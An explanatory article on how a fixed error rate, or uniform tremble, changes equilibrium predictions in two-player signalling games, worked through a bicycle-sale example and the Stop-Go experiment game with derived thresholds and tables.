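# How an error rate changes equilibrium predictions in two-player sequential games

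## What does it mean for players to make mistakes at a fixed rate?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It usually looks for an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player would gain by departing alone, and assumes that players do exactly what they planned. People in laboratory experiments often don't. They press the wrong key, briefly lose track of the rules, or choose for no reason they could give afterwards. A simple way to model these lapses is to assume that each player has the same fixed chance of choosing at random at every move, and that all players know this chance. It is called the error rate and written ε (epsilon).

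When players make mistakes at a fixed rate, an observer sometimes sees moves that the players didn't intend. The error rate can also change what players intend. Players who know that mistakes happen will interpret each other's moves differently, and may then plan differently too. This matters most when one player has information that the other wants, because every move is then also evidence about that information.

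### A game with private information

Suppose a seller is taking a second-hand bicycle to a buyer's house. She knows whether it is sound or faulty, but he does not. She moves first, choosing whether to ride the bicycle or carry it in her van. He sees how she arrives, then decides whether to buy it.

The seller's knowledge of the bicycle is private information. John Harsanyi made games with private information solvable in 1967–68 by adding an opening move by chance, or "Nature", as Slantchev explains in his lecture notes, *Game Theory* (2008). This move settles the state of the world (here, sound or faulty) with probabilities that both players know. The seller then sees the result and the buyer doesn't. The buyer's prior is the probability he gives to "sound" before he has seen anything.

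In the payoffs below, the seller's comes first and the buyer's second. The seller gains 50 from a sale. The buyer gains 40, net of the price, from a sound bicycle and loses 60 from a faulty one. Riding a faulty bicycle across town lowers the seller's payoff by c, which covers effort and minor injuries.

| Bicycle | She arrives | He buys | He declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | riding | 50, 40 | 0, 0 |
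| Sound | by van | 50, 40 | 0, 0 |
| Faulty | riding | 50 − c, −60 | −c, 0 |
| Faulty | by van | 50, −60 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation in which the player might have to move. The seller knows whether her bicycle is sound or faulty, but her strategy has to cover both cases because, as Slantchev points out, the buyer doesn't know which one she has. His best reply depends on what she would have done in each case, and her best move depends on his reply.

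A belief is the probability a player gives to something he cannot see. If the buyer thinks the bicycle is sound with probability μ, buying brings him 40μ − 60(1 − μ) on average and declining brings him nothing. He is indifferent at μ = 0.6, which is his cutoff belief, written k. He buys if μ is above k and declines if it is below.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Say the prior is 0.5, and the buyer expects a seller with a sound bicycle always to ride and a seller with a faulty one to ride a quarter of the time. If she rides up, the probability that the bicycle is sound is

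0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8,

and he buys. If she comes by van, it is zero.

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, given what that player privately knows. Each player is right about the other's strategy but may not know the state, and revises their beliefs about it by Bayes' rule. For example, the buyer knows what the seller would do with each kind of bicycle, but he has to infer which kind he is being offered.

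### How much the first move reveals

With c = 80 and a prior of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which the seller rides if the bicycle is sound and takes the van if it is faulty, and the buyer buys only if she rides. A seller with a faulty bicycle could make a sale by riding, but she would end up with 50 − 80 = −30, which is worse than the zero she gets by taking the van. A seller with a sound bicycle gets 50 by riding and would get nothing by taking the van. This equilibrium is called separating because the informed player intends a different action for each piece of private information, so the action reveals the state.

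If c falls to 20 and the prior rises to 0.7, there is now an equilibrium in which the seller rides in both states and the buyer again buys only if she rides. Riding a faulty bicycle leaves her with 30, which is better than the 0 she gets by not riding. Because she rides in both states, seeing her ride leaves the buyer's belief at 0.7, which is high enough for him to buy. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the informed player intends the same action whatever the private information.

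This equilibrium depends on the buyer refusing any bicycle that comes by van, even though none does in equilibrium. If one did, he couldn't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe, because he would have to divide by zero. Trembles are one way around this problem.

If c stays at 20 and the prior returns to 0.5, neither pattern is an equilibrium. If both kinds of seller rode, the buyer's belief would stay at 0.5, below his cutoff, and he would decline. If only sellers of sound bicycles rode, he would buy from anyone riding, and the others would start riding too. In the equilibrium that remains, a seller with a sound bicycle always rides and a seller with a faulty one rides with probability 2/3. The buyer's belief on seeing her ride is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6, exactly his cutoff, so he is indifferent between buying and declining. If he buys with probability 0.4, riding a faulty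 bicycle yields 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0, the same as taking the van, so a seller with a faulty bicycle is willing to do either.

This is partial pooling, in which the informed player intends one action for certain in one state and mixes in the other, so the action only partly reveals the state. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* give a well-known example, in which a bully sees what a stranger orders for breakfast before deciding whether to pick a fight. When four strangers in five are weak, the strong ones always order beer and the weak ones order it a quarter of the time, which leaves a bully who sees a beer order indifferent between fighting and not fighting.

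A player who mixes between actions is not making mistakes. When the seller rides a faulty bicycle two times in three, both actions are best replies and the proportion is part of the seller's strategy. Mixing involves no mistake under either of the readings that Van Damme (2002) gives in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of equilibrium concepts: a theorist can treat a mixed strategy as deliberate randomising or as another player's estimate of what this one will do.

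### The uniform tremble

Game theorists call a mistake a tremble, as if the player's hand shook while reaching for the right button, and they use trembles in two ways. Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) introduced the older one, in which the theorist shrinks the chance of a tremble to zero and discards equilibria that no such vanishing mistakes can support. In the other, the modeller "takes the possibility of trembles literally", as Rasmusen (2005) puts it in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, and keeps the error rate positive, as a lasting feature of behaviour that can be measured from data.

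In Selten's version, as van Damme describes it, a player about to move suffers with some small probability from "momentary insanity", and an unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action. Selten requires only that the mechanism give every available action a positive probability. The simplest choice is a uniform tremble, which makes every available action equally likely, so a player with two actions who trembles picks between them by a fair coin flip. *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games* (El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1991) uses this model for the students who played its game at the California Institute of Technology.

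Write p for the intended probability of an action, meaning how often the player means to take it when no error occurs. The action can come about in two ways. With probability 1 − ε there is no error, and the player takes the action with probability p. With probability ε there is an error, and the coin picks the action half the time. Adding the two gives the observed probability, which is how often the player actually takes the action:

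observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε/2.

With ε = 0.1, a seller who means to ride for certain rides 95 per cent of the time, and one who means never to ride does so 5 per cent of the time. An intention to ride with probability 2/3 turns into riding 65 per cent of the time. Subtracting a half from both sides shows the pattern:

observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − ε)(p − 1/2).

Errors move the probability of each of the two actions towards one half, reducing its distance from one half by the fraction ε. A player who intends to choose each action half the time therefore does so at any error rate. At ε = 1, players choose each action half the time whatever they intend.

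With m actions to choose from, a tremble picks each with probability 1/m, and the formula becomes

observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε/m.

This requires a finite number of actions. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) addresses the harder case of infinitely many actions, where playing every action with positive probability may not make sense.

The same model has a second description that mentions no mistakes at all: players choose as they like, but must take every action with probability at least ε/m. One direction is immediate, because the formula can never give less than ε/m. For the other, take any set of observed probabilities that respects the minimum, subtract ε/m from each and divide by 1 − ε. The results are never negative. They also add up to one, because the m subtractions remove ε in total and leave 1 − ε to divide. So they are proper intended probabilities, and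 putting them through the formula returns the observed ones. (The division needs ε below 1.)

Berninghaus, Güth and Li (2012), in *Approximate truth of perfectness*, implemented this equivalence with coloured balls. Each participant controlled an urn of 27 balls, and a random draw from the urn decided the move. In one version, the experimenters fixed one red ball and one black, and the participant chose the colours of the other 25. Even if the participant made all 25 red, the chance of drawing black was still 1/27. This is a uniform tremble with ε = 2/27, or about 7 per cent. In the noisiest version, the experimenters fixed nine balls of each colour and left nine free, so ε was 2/3. A participant who coloured all nine free balls red would still draw black one time in three.

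The error rate ε is the probability that a player chooses at random, and a random choice is often the intended one. With two actions, it matches the intended action half the time, so a player who intends one action with certainty makes a visibly wrong move with probability ε/2. An error rate of 20 per cent therefore means one wrong move in ten. With m actions, the probability of a wrong move is ε(m − 1)/m, which approaches ε as m grows. When a player with two actions mixes between them, no single move is visibly wrong, because the player could have intended either.

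Authors also define ε differently. Van Damme explains that in Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, ε is the probability that a player mistakenly takes each particular action, so with m actions the total chance of a mistake is mε. With two actions, their ε of 0.05 is an error rate of 0.1 in the sense used above.

Once errors are possible, "pooling" and "separating" have to refer to intentions, because no observed behaviour is perfectly separating. At ε = 0.1, the separating seller rides 95 per cent of the time with a sound bicycle and 5 per cent of the time with a faulty one. A buyer who starts from even odds and sees her ride up is then 95 per cent sure that the bicycle is sound, whereas without errors he would be certain. A pooling seller intends the same action in both states, and errors distort it equally in both, so the buyer still learns nothing from how she arrives.

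### The assumptions behind a single number

The first assumption is that both players err at the same rate at every decision point. The bicycle game has four decision points: the seller's with a sound bicycle, the seller's with a faulty one, the buyer's after she rides, and the buyer's after she drives. Selten's general version allows each point its own error rate and its own odds for which move an error produces, so even this small game requires eight numbers. The uniform tremble with a common rate requires only one, but it cannot represent a careless buyer facing a careful seller, or a move that is harder to get right than another.

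Errors are also independent. One player's error doesn't affect the chance that the other errs, so at ε = 0.1 the chance that neither errs is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. In longer games, a player who has just made a foolish move is no more likely than anyone else to make another, and the opponent must keep treating that player as a competent one who made a mistake. Van Damme calls this persistent rationality, and critics have attacked it on several grounds. Ken Binmore, for example, argued that theorists should model how people think, and that real people may depart from perfect rationality in systematic ways, which would make an odd move evidence about the player who made it.

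A fixed error rate also takes no account of how much a player loses by making a mistake. In the separating equilibrium above, a seller with a faulty bicycle loses 30 if she rides it by mistake, and under a uniform tremble she does so 5 per cent of the time. If c rises from 80 to 800, the same mistake loses her 750, but she still makes it 5 per cent of the time. Few people would expect that of a real seller. Roger Myerson proposed in 1978 that mistakes with larger losses should be much less likely, and experiments can test whether people do make them less often.

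Finally, the error rate is common knowledge, which means that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The buyer needs the rate to work out how far to trust what he sees, and the seller needs to know that the buyer has it to predict his reply. El-Gamal and colleagues defended this assumption for their experiment by arguing that all their participants were Caltech students, who would see at once from the game's complexity how often they and the others would make mistakes. This seems optimistic, because they treated the rate as unknown to themselves and had to learn about it from the students' choices, while each student was supposed to know it before the first move.

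## How is the equilibrium worked out when only the first mover knows the state of the world?

When players make mistakes, each one has to reply to what the other will actually do, mistakes included. The conditions for an equilibrium are otherwise the same. The Stop-Go game is small enough to solve completely under these conditions. El-Gamal and Palfrey (1996) used it in *Economical experiments* to try out a method for choosing experiments that quickly distinguish between rival theories of behaviour.

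### The rules

Chance picks state a with probability π and state b with probability 1 − π, and both players know π. Player 1 sees the state and chooses Stop or Go. Stop ends the game and gives both players a payoff of 1. After Go, Player 2 chooses Left or Right without having seen the state. The payoffs after Go are as follows, with Player 1's payoff first and A greater than 2.

| State | Left | Right |
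|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 2 | A, 0 |
| b | 2, 0 | 0, A |

Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), who ran the game again online, report in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* that A was 3.33 and π was 0.5 in the 1996 experiment.

After Go, Player 2 is in effect guessing the state. Left is the correct guess in state a and Right in state b. He wins a prize if he guesses correctly, Player 1 wins one if he guesses wrongly, and the other player gets nothing. Player 1's prize is A in state a but only 2 in state b, while Player 2's is 2 in state a and A in state b. Player 1 therefore has to decide whether Player 2 is likely enough to guess wrongly for Go to be worth more than the 1 she is certain to get from Stop.

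### What each player wants to do

Suppose Player 2 has seen Go and believes that the state is a with probability μ. Left brings him 2μ on average and Right brings him A(1 − μ). The two are equal at

k = A/(2 + A),

which is his cutoff belief. He prefers Left if μ is above k and Right if it is below. Since A is greater than 2, k is greater than one half: he needs more than even odds on a before he gives up the chance of the larger prize in b. With A = 4, for example, k is 2/3.

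Player 1's choice depends on L, the observed probability that Player 2 chooses Left. In state a, her expected payoff from Go is A(1 − L), which is more than 1 when L is below (A − 1)/A. In state b, it is 2L, which is more than 1 when L is above 1/2. Because A is greater than 2, (A − 1)/A is greater than 1/2, so the two cutoffs divide the possible values of L into three ranges.

| Observed probability of Left | In state a she prefers | In state b she prefers |
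|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | Go | Stop |
| between 1/2 and (A − 1)/A | Go | Go |
| above (A − 1)/A | Stop | Go |

She is indifferent at L = 1/2 in state b and at L = (A − 1)/A in state a. No value of L makes her want to stop in both states.

### The solution without errors

When an informed player moves first and an uninformed player sees the move and responds, economists call the game a signalling game. MIT's course handout *Finding PBE in Signaling Games* describes how to solve one. The solver guesses a plan for the first player, uses Bayes' rule to find what the second player would believe, finds the second player's best reply, and checks whether the first player would still want to follow the plan. If not, the solver tries another plan.

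Neither separating plan, in which Player 1 chooses Go in only one state, is an equilibrium. If she chose Go only in state a, Player 2 would infer a from Go and choose Left. She would then get 0 in state a, where stopping would have given her 1. If she chose Go only in state b, he would infer b and choose Right, and again she would get 0 instead of 1. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) reaches the same result for a game in which the sender wants to deceive and the receiver wants to guess the sender's type. Because their interests are so opposed, the sender has no reason to follow a plan that reveals the sender's type.

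If she goes in both states, Player 2 learns nothing about the state from Go, so his belief stays at π. If π is below k, he always chooses Right, and she would do better to stop in state b. If π is above k, he always chooses Left, and she would do better to stop in state a. Going in both states can therefore be an equilibrium only if π equals k, because he is then indifferent and can choose Left with a probability between her two cutoffs.

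In Stop-Go, Player 1 cannot stop in both states in equilibrium, whatever Player 2 would believe after seeing Go. Bayes' rule doesn't settle that belief, because he would never expect to see Go. But whatever he believes, he will choose Left with some probability, and at every probability she prefers to go in at least one of the states.

In *Lecture 3* of his MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) suggests that pooling might also include the case where every type of sender mixes in the same proportions. This fails in Stop-Go too. The second mover's belief would again stay at π, so unless π equals k he would have a single best reply, and the first mover's best response to that reply is Go in one state and Stop in the other.

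That leaves plans in which Player 1 mixes in at least one state. She mixes only where she is indifferent, and she can't be indifferent in both states, because L would have to equal both 1/2 and (A − 1)/A. So she mixes in one state and has a definite preference in the other.

If she mixes in state b, L must be 1/2, and at that value she goes for certain in state a. Player 2 will choose Left half the time only if he is indifferent too, so his belief after Go must be exactly k. Writing p_b for the probability that she goes in state b, Bayes' rule requires

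π / (π + (1 − π)p_b) = k, which gives p_b = 2π / (A(1 − π)).

This value is between 0 and 1 as long as π is no greater than k. With A = 4 and π = 0.4, she goes one time in three when the state is b.

If she mixes in state a instead, L must be (A − 1)/A, and she always goes in state b. The same calculation gives p_a = A(1 − π)/(2π), which is a valid probability when π is at least k. So without errors, the equilibrium is always a partial pooling equilibrium except when π = k.

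Each player's proportions depend on the other's payoffs, because Player 2 chooses Left just often enough to keep Player 1 indifferent, and Player 1 goes just often enough to keep Player 2 indifferent. Neither gains anything by getting the proportions right, so players might not arrive at them. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, found some evidence of this in computer programs when they ran four learning algorithms on small signalling games. When the only equilibrium was partially pooling, three of the algorithms failed to converge to it and the fourth converged only some of the time. All four converged reliably in games with a single equilibrium in which every choice was strictly better than the alternative.

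### What errors change

Let p_a and p_b now be the intended probabilities of Go in states a and b, and let q be the intended probability of Left. The corresponding observed probabilities are G_a, G_b and L. As before, each observed probability is ε/2 plus (1 − ε) times the intended probability, so it lies between ε/2 and 1 − ε/2.

A player's own mistakes have no effect on what that player should intend. If Player 1 errs, the coin decides, and it decides in the same way whatever she had in mind. Her intention matters only in the remaining fraction 1 − ε of cases, so intending Go instead of Stop changes her average payoff by

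(1 − ε) × (payoff from Go − 1).

As before, this is positive exactly when Go yields more than 1, so her cutoffs for L are still 1/2 and (A − 1)/A. By the same reasoning, Player 2's cutoff belief is still k.

Each player's mistakes do matter to the other. Player 2 knows that some of the Go moves he sees are accidents, and his belief after Go is now

μ = πG_a / (πG_a + (1 − π)G_b).

Setting this equal to k and rearranging shows that he is indifferent when

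G_a / G_b = A(1 − π) / (2π).

Player 2 prefers Left if the ratio on the left is larger and Right if it is smaller. The ratio measures how strongly Go indicates state a. Without errors, Player 1 could make it as large as she liked by never going in state b. With errors, she can't make it larger than (1 − ε/2)/(ε/2) or smaller than the inverse. At ε = 0.2 she can go at most nine times as often in one state as in the other, and at ε = 0.6 only 2⅓ times as often. Errors therefore limit how much Player 2 can learn from Go, even when Player 1 intends always to go in one state and never in the other.

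### When π is at or below k

If Player 2 learned nothing from Go, he would choose Right. At low error rates the solution is still the one found above, adjusted for mistakes. Player 1 intends to go in state a, so G_a = 1 − ε/2. Player 2 chooses Left half the time, which he does by intending it half the time, since a coin flip leaves one half unchanged. The observed probability of Go in state b then has to keep him indifferent:

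G_b = (1 − ε/2) × 2π / (A(1 − π)).

Her intended probability follows by undoing the effect of the errors:

p_b = (G_b − ε/2) / (1 − ε).

When A = 4, π = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, Player 1 goes 90 per cent of the time in state a and 30 per cent of the time in state b, although she intends to go in state b only 25 per cent of the time. Player 2's belief after Go is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18) = 2/3, which equals his cutoff, as equilibrium requires.

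Without errors, Player 1 would go in state b a third of the time. With an error rate of 0.2, she actually goes 30 per cent of the time, although coin flips alone would have raised the figure towards one half. The figure falls because errors also make her go less often in state a, so she has to go less often in state b to keep Player 2 indifferent. She intends to go in state b less than 30 per cent of the time, because some of her moves there will happen by accident.

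This can continue only until she intends never to go in state b. At that point G_b has fallen to ε/2, its lowest possible value. Putting that into Player 2's indifference condition gives

π(1 − k)(1 − ε/2) = (1 − π)k(ε/2),

and solving for ε gives the threshold

ε₁ = 2π(1 − k) / (π + k − 2πk).

With A = 4 and π = 0.4, it is 0.5.

Above the threshold ε₁, Player 1 intends to go in state a and stop in state b, and Player 2 intends Right. Her strategy makes Go as strong a sign of state a as the errors allow, but Player 2's belief in state a after seeing Go is still below k, so he does best to intend Right. At ε = 0.6, for instance, she goes 70 per cent of the time in state a and 30 per cent of the time in state b, so his belief is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61. He then plays Left only by mistake, with probability ε/2. Because this is below 1/2, she does best to intend to go in state a and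 stop in state b.

This is a separating equilibrium, in which Player 1 intends to go only in state a. It was impossible without errors because Player 2 could infer state a from Go and take the prize. Now, because state b is common, so many of the Go moves Player 2 sees are accidents in state b that he does better to keep guessing b, which lets Player 1 follow this plan.

### When π is above k

Here Player 2 would choose Left if he learned nothing from Go. At low error rates Player 1 intends to go in state b, so G_b = 1 − ε/2, and she mixes in state a. For her to be indifferent there, he must actually choose Left with probability (A − 1)/A. For him to be indifferent, she must actually go in state a with probability

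G_a = (1 − ε/2) × A(1 − π) / (2π).

Their intended probabilities are

p_a = (G_a − ε/2) / (1 − ε) and q = ((A − 1)/A − ε/2) / (1 − ε).

With A = 4, π = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the first mover goes 90 per cent of the time in state b and 20 per cent of the time in state a, though in state a she intends to go only 12.5 per cent of the time. The second mover chooses Left 75 per cent of the time, but he has to intend it about 81 per cent of the time because his mistakes move the observed frequency towards one half.

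Two things can now bring the mixing to an end. One is that p_a falls to zero, which happens at

ε₂ = 2k(1 − π) / (π + k − 2πk).

This is ε₁ with π and k exchanged. Mixing also ends if q rises to one. Left can't come up more often than 1 − ε/2, which is less than the (A − 1)/A that Player 1 needs for indifference once ε is greater than 2/A. The mixing equilibrium therefore requires ε to be below both values.

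If ε₂ is smaller than 2/A, there is a separating equilibrium at error rates between the two, in which Player 1 intends to go only in state b and Player 2 intends Left. With A = 4 and π = 0.9, ε₂ is about 0.36 and 2/A is 0.5. At ε = 0.4, Player 1 goes 80 per cent of the time in state b and 20 per cent of the time in state a. Because state a is so common, Player 2's belief after Go that the state is a is still 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. This is above his cutoff of 2/3, so he intends Left and chooses it 80 per cent of the time. Go would then bring Player 1 only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in state a, so she intends to stop there, but 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in state b, so she intends to go. If ε₂ is larger than 2/A, as with A = 4 and π = 0.8, where ε₂ is 2/3, there is no such range.

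When ε is above 2/A, Player 1 intends to go in both states and Player 2 intends Left. He learns nothing from her action, so his belief stays at π, and Left is his best choice because π is above k. In state b she goes because he will usually guess wrongly. In state a he will usually guess correctly, but he mistakenly chooses Right with probability ε/2. Going therefore gives her an expected payoff of Aε/2, which is more than the certain 1 from not going when ε is above 2/A. With A = 4 and ε = 0.6, her expected payoff from Go in state a is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

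Player 1 never makes the corresponding bet when π is below k. Player 2 then intends Right, so she would be going in state b in the hope that he chose Left by mistake. Her payoff if he did is only 2, so the bet's expected payoff is 2 × ε/2 = ε, which is less than 1 whenever ε is below 1. This is why there are only two cases below k, compared with three above it.

### The five cases together

In the table, "mixes" means that the intended probability comes from the formula (observed probability − ε/2)/(1 − ε).

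| Conditions | Intended: Go in a; Go in b; Left | Observed: Go in a; Go in b; Left |
|---|---|---|
| π ≤ k, ε ≤ ε₁ | 1; mixes; 1/2 | 1 − ε/2; (1 − ε/2) × 2π/(A(1 − π)); 1/2 |
| π ≤ k, ε > ε₁ | 1; 0; 0 | 1 − ε/2; ε/2; ε/2 |
| π > k, ε ≤ ε₂ and ε ≤ 2/A | mixes; 1; mixes | (1 − ε/2) × A(1 − π)/(2π); 1 − ε/2; (A − 1)/A |
| π > k, ε₂ < ε ≤ 2/A | 0; 1; 1 | ε/2; 1 − ε/2; 1 − ε/2 |
| π > k, ε > 2/A | 1; 1; 1 | 1 − ε/2; 1 − ε/2; 1 − ε/2 |

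Balietti and colleagues list the same five cases, lettered A to E, in an appendix, and their formulas for the intended probabilities match those given here, but two of their conditions are misprinted. Case C, the first row here, has ε₂ where it should have ε₁. The two thresholds add up to 2, so ε₂ is at least 1 whenever π is at or below k. The printed condition therefore excludes nothing, and case C overlaps with case D. Case E, the last row here, omits the requirement that ε exceed 2/A, so it overlaps with cases A and B. Anyone who programs the model from that appendix should correct both conditions.

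### Why there is only one equilibrium

The argument so far shows that each case is an equilibrium under its own conditions, but not that there are no other equilibria. This matters for experiments because a theory with several equilibria makes no definite prediction without a way to select one.

Suppose there were two equilibria for the same A, π and ε, with Player 2 choosing Left more often in the second. As L rises, Player 1 becomes less willing to go in state a and more willing to go in state b. Go is therefore no stronger a sign of state a in the second equilibrium than in the first, so Player 2's belief is no higher. Since he chooses Left more often in the second, Left must be at least as good as Right for him there, and his belief must be at least k. In the first, he chooses Left less often than he could, so Right must be at least as good as Left, and his belief must be at most k. His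 belief must therefore be exactly k in both.

L can have more than one equilibrium value only by coincidence. Between two such values, Player 1's intentions are fixed: she goes only in a, in both states, or only in b. These plans leave Player 2's belief at exactly k only if ε = ε₁, π = k, or ε = ε₂, respectively. Otherwise L has a single equilibrium value. Player 1's behaviour is then also settled, because she either has a definite preference in both states or mixes in the one proportion that keeps Player 2 indifferent.

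The exceptions are the borders between the cases. With A = 4, π = 0.4 and ε exactly 0.5, Player 1 intends to go only in state a, and Player 2 can choose Left with any observed probability from 25 to 50 per cent. That probability drops from a half just below this error rate to about a quarter just above it. At ε = 2/A, Player 1 has a similar range of possibilities in state a, since Player 2 intends Left for certain and she is still indifferent. At ε = 1, the coin determines every move, so intentions don't matter.

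### Why A has to be greater than 2

If A is exactly 2, Player 1's two cutoffs for L coincide at 1/2, and she can be indifferent in both states at once. Player 2's indifference fixes the ratio of G_a to G_b, but this is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of probabilities satisfy it. If π is also 0.5, he is indifferent whenever she goes equally often in the two states. She could intend always to go, always to stop, or anything in between, and as long as he chose Left half the time each of these would be an equilibrium. (If A were below 2, the cutoffs would change places, and for some values of L she would prefer to stop in both states.)

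The exclusion matters for the experiment that Balietti and colleagues ran. By their measure, the most informative design has π = 0.5 and A as close to 2 as possible without reaching it. They set A to exactly 2, reasoning that participants wouldn't be able to tell 2.000 from 2.001. That is surely right, but the difference changes the equilibrium predictions. At 2.001 there is one equilibrium, in which Player 1 intends to go in state a and almost always in state b. At 2, a participant who always stops is also playing an equilibrium strategy, but the formula in the first row of the table would count every such stop as an error.

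## Which error rates, payoffs and priors make the first move revealing?

At low error rates, the first mover in Stop-Go reveals part of what she knows for almost every prior. At higher error rates, she intends either to act differently in the two states or to act the same in both, depending on π and A. The figures below are calculated from the formulas for the five cases and are not experimental results. They use A = 10/3, which corresponds to prizes of $10 and $6 against $3 for stopping, the stakes Balietti and colleagues report for the 1996 experiment. Player 2's cutoff belief k is then 0.625, and 2/A is 0.6.

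### The map

On a chart with π from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and ε from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis, partial pooling fills the lower middle. Its upper edge rises from the bottom left corner to the top of the chart at π = 0.625. To the right of that point, the edge is flat at ε = 0.6 until π is about 0.795, and then it falls to the bottom right corner.

Player 1 separates everywhere above the left-hand edge, intending to go only in state a. In the upper-right block, where π is above 0.625 and ε is above 0.6, she pools, intending to go in both states. She separates the other way in the small wedge between this block and the falling edge below it, intending to go only in state b.

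| Prior π | Partial pooling | Separating | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ε up to 0.125 | above 0.125 (Go in a) | never |
| 0.2 | up to 0.26 | above 0.26 (Go in a) | never |
| 0.5 | up to 0.75 | above 0.75 (Go in a) | never |
| 0.7 | up to 0.6 | never | above 0.6 |
| 0.8 | up to 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.6 (Go in b) | above 0.6 |
| 0.9 | up to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.6 (Go in b) | above 0.6 |

Many of these error rates are very high. At ε = 0.75, a player who always intends to go stops by accident three times in eight. At ε = 0.2, or one wrong move in ten, every prior between about 0.16 and 0.94 leads to partial pooling, apart from the tie at π = k. So if people make mistakes at about that rate, an experimenter who wants to see separation in this game needs a very lopsided prior. No prior will produce pooling at that rate, because pooling requires ε to be above 0.6.

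### Even odds

At π = 0.5, the equilibrium is partially pooling for ε up to 0.75. Player 1 intends to go in state a and mixes in state b, where her observed probability of going is 0.6(1 − ε/2). Player 2 chooses Left exactly half the time.

| ε | Go in a, observed | Go in b, intended | Go in b, observed | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
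| 0.4 | 80% | 47% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |

As ε rises from 0 to 0.6, her intended probability of going in b halves, while the observed probability falls by less than a third. Her intention has to fall to keep Player 2's belief after Go at his cutoff of 0.625. If ε were 0.4 and she still meant to go in b 60 per cent of the time, she would actually go there 56 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent in a. Player 2's belief after Go would then be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.56), or about 0.59. This is below his cutoff, so he would intend Right, and she would do better not to go in b. She would therefore lower her intended probability of going there until his belief returned to 0.625.

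The two frequencies of Go therefore decline together, in a fixed ratio of five to three.

As the error rate rises, her intentions also become more revealing, but her actions become less revealing. Without errors, she goes 40 percentage points more often in a than in b, as she intends. At ε = 0.75 the intended gap is 100 points, but the observed gap is only 25. In the separating region, she always intends to go in a and never in b, so the observed gap is 1 − ε. At ε = 0.9 she goes 55 per cent of the time in a and 45 per cent in b, so Player 2 learns very little from her move.

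### Following π = 0.9 upwards

A prior of 0.9 passes through three regions. Both players mix at low error rates, so both have intentions that adjust.

| ε | Go in a: intended, observed | Go in b, observed | Left: intended, observed | Belief in a after Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5%, 18.5% | 100% | 70%, 70% | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 14.0%, 17.6% | 95% | 72.2%, 70% | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 8.3%, 16.7% | 90% | 75%, 70% | 0.625 |
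| 0.3 | 1.1%, 15.7% | 85% | 78.6%, 70% | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0%, 20% | 80% | 100%, 80% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0%, 25% | 75% | 100%, 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 100%, 65% | 65% | 100%, 65% | 0.90 |

As ε rises from 0 to 0.3, Player 1 almost stops intending Go in state a, but her observed frequency of Go there falls by only three percentage points because errors replace nearly all the Go moves she no longer intends. Player 2's observed frequency of Left doesn't change. If he still intended Left 70 per cent of the time at ε = 0.2, he would actually choose it 66 per cent of the time, and Go in state a would be worth 0.34 × 10/3, or about 1.13, to Player 1. She would then intend Go in both states, so seeing Go would give him no information about the state, and he would want to choose Left more often.

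At ε = 0.3125 Player 1's intended probability of going in a reaches zero, so she can't lower it any further. Player 2 chooses Left 70 per cent of the time just below this error rate and 84 per cent of the time just above it, where he always intends Left. Player 1's frequencies don't jump, since she was already going in a only by accident.

At ε = 0.6, Player 1's behaviour in state a changes abruptly. She chooses Go 30 per cent of the time just below this error rate, always by accident, and 70 per cent of the time just above it, where Go is her intended move. Player 2 still chooses Left 70 per cent of the time, but his accidental choices of Right are now common enough to make Go worthwhile for her. His belief that the state is a after seeing Go rises from 0.79 to 0.9, the same as his prior.

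At a boundary, one player is indifferent, so a small change in the other's behaviour can reverse that player's preference. The largest reversals are at low priors. With π = 0.1, raising ε from 0.12 to 0.13 cuts the frequency of Left from 50 per cent to 6.5 per cent. Real players are unlikely to switch so sharply, since they would all have to know the error rate to within a percentage point. The game is also a poor instrument near a boundary, because a small misjudgement of ε greatly changes the forecast.

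### How accidents provide cover

The separating regions exist because Player 2 cannot tell an intended Go from an accidental one. Suppose π = 0.1 and Player 1 intends to go only in state a. At ε = 0.1, Player 2's belief after Go is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. This is above his cutoff, so he intends Left, she loses her prize, and the plan fails as it does without errors. At ε = 0.2, his belief is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5, so he intends Right and she can keep to her plan.

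Economists have found the same effect in games where people communicate. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) describes an example by Roger Myerson in which no equilibrium conveys any information if the messenger is reliable, but a sender and a receiver can communicate if they use a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. Because messages sometimes go missing, the receiver can't be sure that silence means the sender chose not to write. The receiver's beliefs therefore vary less from one message to another, and the sender has less to fear from each.

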